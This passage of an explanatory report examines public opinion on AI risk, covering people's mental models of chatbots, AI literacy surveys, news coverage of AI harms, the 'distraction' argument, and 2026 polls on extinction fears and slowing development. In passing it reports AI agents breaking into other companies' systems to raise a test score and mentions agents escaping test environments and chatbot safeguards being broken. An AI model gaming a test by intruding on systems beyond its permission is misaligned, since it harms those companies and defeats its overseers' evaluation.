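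Her neighbour, who believes that chatbots follow a script, would reach a similar conclusion. If someone wrote every reply in advance, a harmful reply is a programmer's fault, and the programmer can rewrite it. 72% of respondents chose one of the three wrong answers, all of which imply that a person wrote everything a chatbot says. The argument about loss of control depends on there being no such author. Because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour by hand, they have no entry to delete when it does something bad.

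When Ruth hears that OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to improve a test score, she has to explain it in a way that fits what she already believes. She might decide that an employee told them to do it, or that journalists exaggerated. She might also decide that these agents are a different kind of machine from ChatGPT. Then she could go on thinking chatbots are harmless while becoming quite frightened of "AI".

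The correct answer might not alarm her either. Guessing the next word sounds harmless, and people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" start from roughly that description. A question about whether developers can predict everything a model will do would be more relevant to the debate over control. Searchlight's data are public, so a researcher could check whether people who picture a database worry less than others. Mishra does not report that comparison and is more concerned about misplaced trust, since people who think a chatbot retrieves checked facts will be slow to doubt it. Only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means making things up.

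### Films and fiction

Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew let them answer in their own words. She thinks films have "primed" people who know little about training data or bias to a degree that didn't happen with smartphones, since she couldn't remember a film about a sinister one. When Pew asked Americans about the internet in 1999, 62% liked having access to so much information, and few showed the kind of anxiety people now have about AI. Yam also attributes this difference to the fact that people chose to go online, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI.

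A University of Texas at Austin study, described in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, found that people who believed entertainment portrays AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a rival for jobs or a tool of surveillance. Fiction may have given them these images, since few films are about AI replacing clerks. But someone who already feared robots would also be more likely to find *The Terminator* realistic, so the study cannot show which came first.

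Fiction can also make people less worried. Someone who has seen a dozen films about murderous robots may dismiss a serious warning about AI as science fiction. The films also mislead viewers about the safety community's main argument, because their machines usually hate or fear people, and the argument does not require an AI to feel anything about people.

### Experience at work

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work. People can learn things about AI at work that they would not learn at home, because they know what a good result looks like and what would be lost if a machine did the job. One schoolteacher told Pew that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and creativity, and that adults who remember a world without it must pass these abilities on. She formed this view by watching pupils, and she might know more about AI's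 effect on them than an engineer does.

Most people's expectations about jobs in general, however, cannot come from their own jobs alone. In an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, described in Communications of the ACM, 62% thought AI would have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. At least 34% therefore expected a major impact on workers without expecting one on themselves. These beliefs are compatible, since some of these people were retired and AI could transform the labour market without touching every occupation. But they must have got their idea of what will happen to other workers from something other than their own jobs.

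People outside the field may get some of their views from AI companies. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that nearly six in ten people agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. They were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. We don't know how many had heard the prediction before taking the survey. The study also found that employers were among the groups most excited about AI, which is unsurprising because they could save on wages if AI does their employees' work.

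### Trust in companies, governments and parties

People who cannot inspect a model can still judge the organisation that runs it. In the UK government's regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people preferred to share data with services involving the National Health Service and were less willing when big technology companies were involved. In February 2026, only 8% of Americans told Pew that they had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 5% had that much confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively.

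Rules can also affect how comfortable people are with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (March 2025) reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents, run with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation covered it, up from 62% in 2023. NatCen, the research organisation whose panel was used, found this view was common across the political spectrum. A law need not improve anyone's understanding of AI, so these people were probably thinking about who would be responsible if it went wrong.

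Republican and Democratic voters in the US don't yet differ much on AI. If they took their opinions from party leaders, we would expect a large gap, as on guns or abortion. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found no difference in concern, but did find one in views on regulation.

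Party seems to matter more when the question mentions the government. Good Morning America reports that in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and that in 2026, under Donald Trump, 74% did. Democrats and people who lean towards them make up about half of Pew's sample, so this change alone should have raised the national figure by about ten points. It rose by only five, from 62% to 67%, so distrust must have fallen among everyone else. The most likely reason is that people were judging the administration in office rather than responding to anything new they had learned about regulating AI.

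There is less evidence on how doctors, clergy, union leaders and friends influence people's views, though they may matter more than politicians in ordinary life. An experiment could measure their influence by showing everyone the same proposal and randomly varying who appears to endorse it.

### A test that went out of date

Many specialists suspect that the public's views rest on ignorance. One survey seems to support them, but its respondents had never used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet released. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, gave 1,547 American adults 20 statements about AI to mark true, false or "don't know". Only 16% passed by scoring above 60%. Ai2's *America needs AI literacy now* is dated January 2023 but gives the date of the survey as late 2021. Cosmic Log's *Are you illiterate about AI?* (2021) reported the result on 8 December of that year,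 almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

The survey's date matters because some of the correct answers have since changed. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, 79% of respondents "incorrectly" believed that AI could write basic software by itself. Coding agents now do this. Ai2 also marked as wrong the 70% who thought that AI was a single program able to do a broad range of tasks, explaining that AI programs could perform only narrow ones. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, so the respondents' answer describes AI in 2026 better than Ai2's does. The 64% who thought that AI could transcribe conversations as well as a person were also marked wrong, but their answer is now much easier to defend.

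Suppose Marta got ten answers right in 2021, and these three statements were among her mistakes. If a new answer key accepted all three, she would score 13 and pass without changing her mind about anything. Her brother, who had passed with 13 and got these three right, would drop to ten and fail. We can't work out how many of the real respondents would pass without knowing how each of them answered all 20 questions.

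Marta may have been lucky rather than far-sighted, having overestimated the AI of 2021 because she had seen too many films. But a test of this kind measures how far people agree with experts at a particular date, and the experts may be unsure themselves. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, hesitated over whether AI could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist, though he had contributed to research on that question. A system may match doctors in a laboratory and do worse in a hospital.

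Any claim that the public is ignorant about AI should therefore come with the test's date and questions. Statements about what AI cannot do will go out of date sooner than statements about how it learns. People did rather well on the latter in 2021, when 73% knew that AI learns from large amounts of data. Some questions that stay current test very little. YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily users, knew that LLM stands for "large language model", but a person can know this and still think that the model is a database.

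### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that people distrust a technology because they don't know enough about it. If that is right, educating them should increase their trust. Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers hold this view of the public, and cited the University College London survey as evidence.

The case for education has some merit. A short lesson could correct the mistaken database picture, and in some studies people who know more about AI see less risk in it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several of these, including research in Germany in which people who knew more about AI saw fewer risks and more benefits. It also cites a comparison in which American graduate students in computing were more positive about AI than the general public. The second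 result is weaker evidence that education changes views, because people who dislike AI seldom take a degree in it.

People can have good reasons for distrusting AI that don't depend on technical knowledge. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, asked about eight specific uses of AI instead of AI in general. Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned than others about certain uses, such as facial recognition in policing, which Modhvadia said affects their communities disproportionately. Learning how neural networks work would not resolve the concerns of a man who expects the police to stop him because of a false match. Evidence that the system had become more accurate would be relevant, but he would still want to know who was using it and how he could complain.

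Many people have also learned about AI by being harmed by it. Two-thirds of respondents in the British survey said they had experienced harms such as false information, financial fraud or deepfakes, according to ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), written for translators and interpreters. The exact figure is doubtful because people can't always tell whether a fraud involved AI.

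The survey did find one serious gap in knowledge. While 61% of respondents had heard of large language models, only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. People cannot object to a system they have never heard of. The deficit model predicts that informing them would increase their trust, but a benefit claimant who learned that software was assessing her case might well trust the welfare office less. So people can lack knowledge of AI without that being the reason they distrust it.

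### Does knowledge raise or lower concern?

Studies of AI literacy reach conflicting conclusions, partly because they measure different attitudes. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (none) to 5 (all, submitted as written). Each additional correct answer was associated with a score 0.05 points lower, so students ten answers apart would differ by about half a point on average. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 insurance executives which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the more knowledgeable ones.

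Tully and colleagues' explanation for this result is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand how it works, and the resulting awe makes them want to use it. Consistent with this, the relationship reversed for tasks that did not seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, and more knowledgeable people were keener on AI.

In a study of 1,000 people recruited online, less knowledgeable people were more ready to use AI and more afraid of it, and they thought it was less capable. Someone with ten fewer correct answers would score about 0.4 points higher on readiness to use AI and about 0.9 points higher on fear of its impact on humanity. People can evidently use AI eagerly while fearing it and thinking it rather limited, so it is a mistake to treat heavy use as a sign of support.

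Tully and colleagues agree with the German research about fear, but they disagree about willingness to use AI with other work that Palm and colleagues review. In that work, people with more knowledge and experience were more willing to use self-driving cars and AI in surgery. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks, because driving a car seems less human than writing a love poem. Tully and colleagues also point out that many earlier studies asked people how much they thought they knew, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may overestimate their knowledge.

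In the researchers' own comparison of 27 countries, people were more receptive to AI where AI literacy was lower. But the researchers measured literacy through things like job titles, courses and programming activity, which describe a country's technology workers better than its public. The relationship also shrank by about two-fifths once they adjusted for health, education and income.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge does not always reassure people. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?*, a summary of a 2025 national survey, treats it as a myth that people who feel informed about a subject will feel positive about it, and names AI as an exception. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, notes that practical experience of an AI application usually makes people more positive about it, but that familiarity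 with the task it automates may reduce their support, as it might for a nurse who knows how much judgement her work requires. In the research on cars and surgery, autonomous weapons were the exception, as people with more knowledge and experience were no more supportive of them.

What people know therefore seems to matter more than how much they know. Learning how AI works probably makes it less mysterious and somewhat less frightening, while learning where it is used, or what it would replace, can give people new objections. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and people who like AI are more likely to read about it. A course on language models might leave Ruth less awed by chatbots and less afraid of robots. But if she also learned that nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand, she might have her first good reason to worry about losing control of one.

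## What does news coverage tell people, and whom does it quote?

People get much of their information about AI's dangers from the news, so journalists influence the debate by choosing which risks to report and whom to ask about them. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment on the same day that a council finds its software has been cutting people's benefits by mistake, an editor with room for one story has to choose between them. The reporter then decides whether to ask a chief executive, a university researcher or a benefit claimant what went wrong.

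Communication researchers call editors' influence over which issues the public considers important agenda-setting, a term they trace to a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. This influence is probably strongest for risks that people can't observe themselves. Someone claiming benefits, for example, may never learn that software assessed her case unless a journalist finds out. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal and problems with COMPAS, an American program for predicting who will reoffend.

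### Which risks get covered

Allaham and colleagues looked at English-language articles about AI published by news sites in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024, and were able to download 42,853 of them. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise any harms or risks mentioned, and sort the summaries into categories. The model found at least one harm or risk in 16,312 articles.

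About half of these articles (50.6%) covered what the researchers call societal risks, mainly economic harm, such as job losses, and deception, especially in politics. A third (32.9%) covered risks to people's legal rights, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Cognitive risks, which include relying on AI too much, appeared in 14.2%, and unsafe content, such as faked sexual images, in 8.3%. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks and 1.9% environmental ones. An article could count in several categories. Less than 3% of all 42,853 articles mentioned existential risks. Front-page stories and passing remarks were counted equally, so existential risks may have been more prominent than the figure suggests, but they were far from the main subject of AI news.

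The order of the categories is more reliable than the exact percentages. GPT-4o's choices often differed from those of two researchers who had sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, though many of its answers were also plausible. About 15% were plainly wrong. The team therefore reported only the six of twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that the researchers found. One category they dropped was structure and power, so we can't tell from the study how often the news covered the concentration of power, one of the AI ethics community's main concerns.

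*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used seven risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and this time GPT-4o agreed well with their own sorting of a sample. The two most covered categories were socioeconomic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones, and malicious use of AI, which appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones. Harm from the way people interact with AI, such as unsafe reliance on it, was covered least, at about 9% overall. The countries differed significantly in every category except privacy and security.

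The choice of categories affects how common talk of catastrophe seems. MIT's list has no category for existential risk. It groups the danger of AI escaping human control with ordinary technical failure, and 20% of the American articles fell into that combined category. People could support opposite claims about whether the news is obsessed with catastrophe by quoting either this figure or the 7% from the other study. The two studies also draw on the same news database over the same months, so they don't independently confirm each other where they agree.

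Both studies used only free articles in English, and more than 70% of the articles sought were unavailable, often because of paywalls. The data also end in October 2024, before the agents' break-ins of July 2026, so loss of control may well take up more of the news now.

### Left, right and what "bias" means

Right-leaning American news outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Both sides were worried about biased AI, but they often disagreed about who its victims were. According to Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets complained that ChatGPT's training made it favour the left, and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a woman who was wrongfully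 arrested while eight months pregnant after a facial recognition system matched her to a carjacking suspect.

Coverage of technical safety also differed by outlets' political leaning. Left-leaning outlets tended to report that AI was unreliable, with examples such as how easily ChatGPT's safeguards could be broken. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might become powerful enough to wipe out humanity. In the 27-country study, too, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% compared with 2.4%).

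Some of these comparisons rest on few articles. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. In Australia and its region, 23.1% of right-leaning articles mentioned existential risks and 61.5% mentioned societal ones, but both percentages are consistent with a total of 13 articles.

In Britain, political differences in AI coverage may have faded. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford found in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Allaham and colleagues note that a later study of British headlines, mostly about ChatGPT, found no strong polarisation.

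### Who gets to be an expert

The Reuters Institute's British study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, also counted the sources used in eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets. A third of the articles relied on sources from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Twelve percent of articles mentioned Elon Musk. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a study of German public opinion that reviews earlier research on news coverage, reports that only 4% of the British articles cited anyone from civil society, such as campaigners or charities, and that a German study found the same percentage.

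These British figures are from before ChatGPT, when much AI news was about product launches and investments. Industry still led in a newer US count. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Everyone else shared the remaining third, leaving little room for people harmed by AI. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat does not say how many articles she read, and she works for a firm that studies the politics of technology and is critical of the industry, so her figures need more checking than the others.

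Her examples of wording are easier to assess. The New York Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". This wording suggests that people inside companies have the real knowledge of AI and that outsiders only comment on it. SecureBio's testing is a counterexample.

Companies were less dominant in Germany. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, studied ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024 and found that scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often. They also distinguished between people who knew how to build AI, people who had scientific knowledge of how it works, and people who assessed its effects professionally. The builders were the most common, and many had links to AI companies. German readers therefore heard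 from many scientists but got few independent judgements of how well the technology worked.

How often the news quotes experts also depends on who counts as one. Lüders and colleagues revisit an older count of 399 American newspaper articles on AI, in which business sources appeared in 258 articles and researchers in 116. Another 94 articles had sources such as ethicists, whom the original study had classed as "non-science experts". Adding these to the articles with researchers brings the total to 210, much closer to the figure for business.

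Few of the people quoted were women. *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* reports an analysis of English-language news from 2023 by the consultancy AKAS. It found that the media quoted five men, including Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, eight times as often as they quoted all 42 women on Time magazine's list of influential people in AI combined, or about 67 times as often per person. The comparison is lopsided because it sets five very famous men against every woman on the list. An older study of academics, Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, found that women made up 6% of its sample of AI researchers and received 6.7% of the news mentions. Journalists therefore mentioned the women roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the sample included very few women.

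Counting sources doesn't show what they said or whether the journalist believed them. A reporter may quote a chief executive to rebut him. Executives also disagree with each other and sometimes contradict themselves. Altman has promoted AI for years, but he has also said that it could do "significant harm to the world". A newspaper that quotes many company sources could therefore be too optimistic about AI or too alarming.

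These counts also leave out online video, podcasts and newsletters, where people who follow AI closely, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, publish without needing a journalist to quote them. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked beyond newspapers to posts on Twitter and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. They found three recurring arguments, about how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. But their data end in 2024, and they studied the arguments rather than the size of each audience, so it is still unclear how much of the debate has moved to podcasts and video.

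### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". This complaint, which the ethics community often makes about the safety community, is usually called the distraction argument.

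Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and blogs. It starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, and they argue for regulating themselves.
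- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true. The four effects are all empirical, causal claims. The other premise is mostly empirical too, because it depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another, though people must also decide how much lost attention counts as a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues' version requires all four effects, but a critic of the safety community needs only one. For example, it would be serious enough if talk about extinction had caused legislators alone to neglect present harms.

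Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. The British figures on news sources support the view that talk of existential risk did not make executives prominent, since they already dominated AI news years before their 2023 statement on extinction.

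The evidence on companies is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from Gemini "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline for further testing. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it, but not what companies emphasise when they talk to ministers.

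Their example of a politician is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. One of his objections was that it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These are good counterexamples to the claim that politicians cared only about the future. But the distraction argument depends on comparing what Newsom and Biden did with what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and we don't know what they would have done.

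Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They deny that attention must be a fixed sum, but concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might spend money on removing prejudice from the training data, which might do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper's criticisms are mostly fair, but they show only that the argument's supporters have not proved their case, not that nobody has been distracted.

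### Testing the argument on readers

Part of the distraction argument is that alarming stories about extinction make people forget about biased software. If so, people should be less concerned about it just after reading such stories. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

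Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about immediate harms, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

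The stories about catastrophe made people take catastrophe more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. That is about the change we would see if one reader in four raised their rating by a point and the others kept theirs the same.

Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose. After reading about catastrophe, people in the first experiment rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the third experiment the rise was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

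In the second experiment, however, stories about catastrophe lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. This was the largest of the reported effects on immediate harms. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four results would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. However, the third experiment included no British participants, so it could not show whether the drop in the second experiment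 had come from them.

Some campaigners make nearly the opposite complaint, that the public ignores stories about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They come from campaigning and policy organisations that want the public to act, so they have good reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, extinction does not compete strongly with other issues for most people's attention.

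### Editors, funders and legislators

These experiments measured what individuals thought soon after reading a few headlines. They don't show what years of such headlines would do, and they show even less about how institutions would respond. A reader can rate both extinction and biased hiring at nine out of ten, but editors have limited space, foundations have limited budgets, and parliaments have limited time, so attention to one risk can leave less for the other.

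In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says that Gilardi and Hoes's result leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts their work with that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

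Distraction could happen without appearing in an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. If an editor with room for one story chooses a story about an escaped AI agent over one about faulty benefits software, her readers never hear about the software, but they don't become less concerned about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey suggests that most people in Britain were already unaware of such software.

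News archives could show whether editors have made this choice. The articles that Allaham and colleagues collected cover about 17 months on either side of the extinction statement of May 2023. If coverage of extinction was crowding out other risks, the second half should contain fewer articles about discrimination and privacy than we would otherwise expect. Researchers would need to look at the number of articles as well as their share. If a newspaper published 30 articles on discrimination out of 100 on AI risk before the statement, and 60 out of 300 afterwards, the share would have fallen from 30% to 20% even though the number had doubled. Researchers would also have to allow for ChatGPT, which came out six months before the statement and gave journalists many new things to write about.

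## How widely is concern shared, and who has joined the argument?

In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies said that development should slow down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken soon afterwards, in which 69% of American adults said they had followed the news of these calls. Interest had clearly spread well beyond the people who follow frontier models closely, though some of the 69% may have seen only a headline.

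At least five other national polls that autumn asked about the dangers of AI or the pace of its development. A Politico poll asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were about a threat to human survival. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos had people rate a list of risks, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers both harm and pace. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC result on pace.

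| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certainly" will, 20% "significant" risk, 26% "moderate" |
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? Should development slow or stop? | Most worry that models will; very few want to stop completely |
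| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% "very", 35% "somewhat" |
| AP-NORC, in Bull | Released 8 October | Adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast" |
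| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% "high risk" |

Depending on which poll we quote, either 33% or 73% of Americans fear for the survival of humanity.

### How wording changes the result

Those two figures are closer than they look. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were "very" concerned with those who were "somewhat" concerned, and someone can be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction without calling the risk high. In Politico's poll, 37% thought AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or was almost certain to do so. The strongest answers in the three polls come to 33%, 37% and 38%. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, a somewhat lower 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026,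 *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About a third of Americans seem to take the possibility very seriously, and roughly another third seem to have milder worries.

Poll results also depend on how many people give no opinion. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said its effect was negative and 11% said it was positive, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. If the two samples held the same views, getting the undecided half to answer added about 18 points to "bad" and 31 to "good". People without a firm opinion may therefore be less negative about AI than the headlines suggest. The questions differed in other ways too, so the exact split is uncertain.

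Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster, the reason given for pausing was that AI was already good enough, and the reason given for continuing was that more advanced AI could bring important benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. People who wanted slower progress but no halt had an obvious answer in Quinnipiac's poll, but in Politico's they had to choose between two answers they disagreed with or say they didn't know.

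Polls that ask about speed and safety separately can also miss which one people would put first. CBS News reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Many people evidently want both but would give up the lead before safety.

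Poll results are more consistent on which dangers worry people most. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, and CBS News reports the same order. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. All of these ranked well ahead of extinction. AI researchers in the University College London survey had much the same priorities.

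Comparisons with other countries are rougher. In 2023, 28% of Britons told the Office for National Statistics that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. This is half the share of Americans who called AI bad for society in October 2026, but the questions differ and the surveys were three years apart. The two countries look more alike on regulation. Most UK residents told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and 66% of Americans want more regulation, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Attitudes in China may differ more. After weeks of interviews there, Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that people accepted AI less because they were optimistic than because they were practical about a technology they expected to arrive anyway.

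### What people think and how much it matters to them

Most Americans were worried about AI long before the autumn of 2026. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% of more than 4,400 adults said AI could threaten humanity's future. In Politico's poll more than three years later, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The questions were worded differently, but the results show no sign of a large shift in opinion.

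The share who think AI is moving too fast has not clearly risen either. It was 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), 71% in May (YouGov, 2026), and 64% in October (AP-NORC). Some opinions hardened a little. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error, and Navigator found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025.

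Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people relative to others, rose much faster. Navigator asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. By then AI had caught up with crime and taxes but was still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

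Poll wording affects how many voters call AI important as much as it affects their stated opinions of AI, because more people name AI when they can name more issues. An October poll by the New York Times and Siena, cited in Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), found that fewer than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In Jain's June poll, 6% put AI among their top two issues. When voters could rate every issue separately, 44% called AI "very important" to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI still ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and 84% called the economy very important. In Gallup's October ranking, also reported by Cato, AI and data centres came tenth of eleven, ahead only of climate change.

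Going by Jain's numbers, most voters who rank AI highly also do not seem to do so because they fear extinction. In that poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but 25% thought it was likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% therefore expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. Since 6% of all voters ranked AI that high, about two-thirds of them did not think it was likely to kill everyone. That fraction is approximate because the percentages are rounded, and the poll was taken before the July break-ins.

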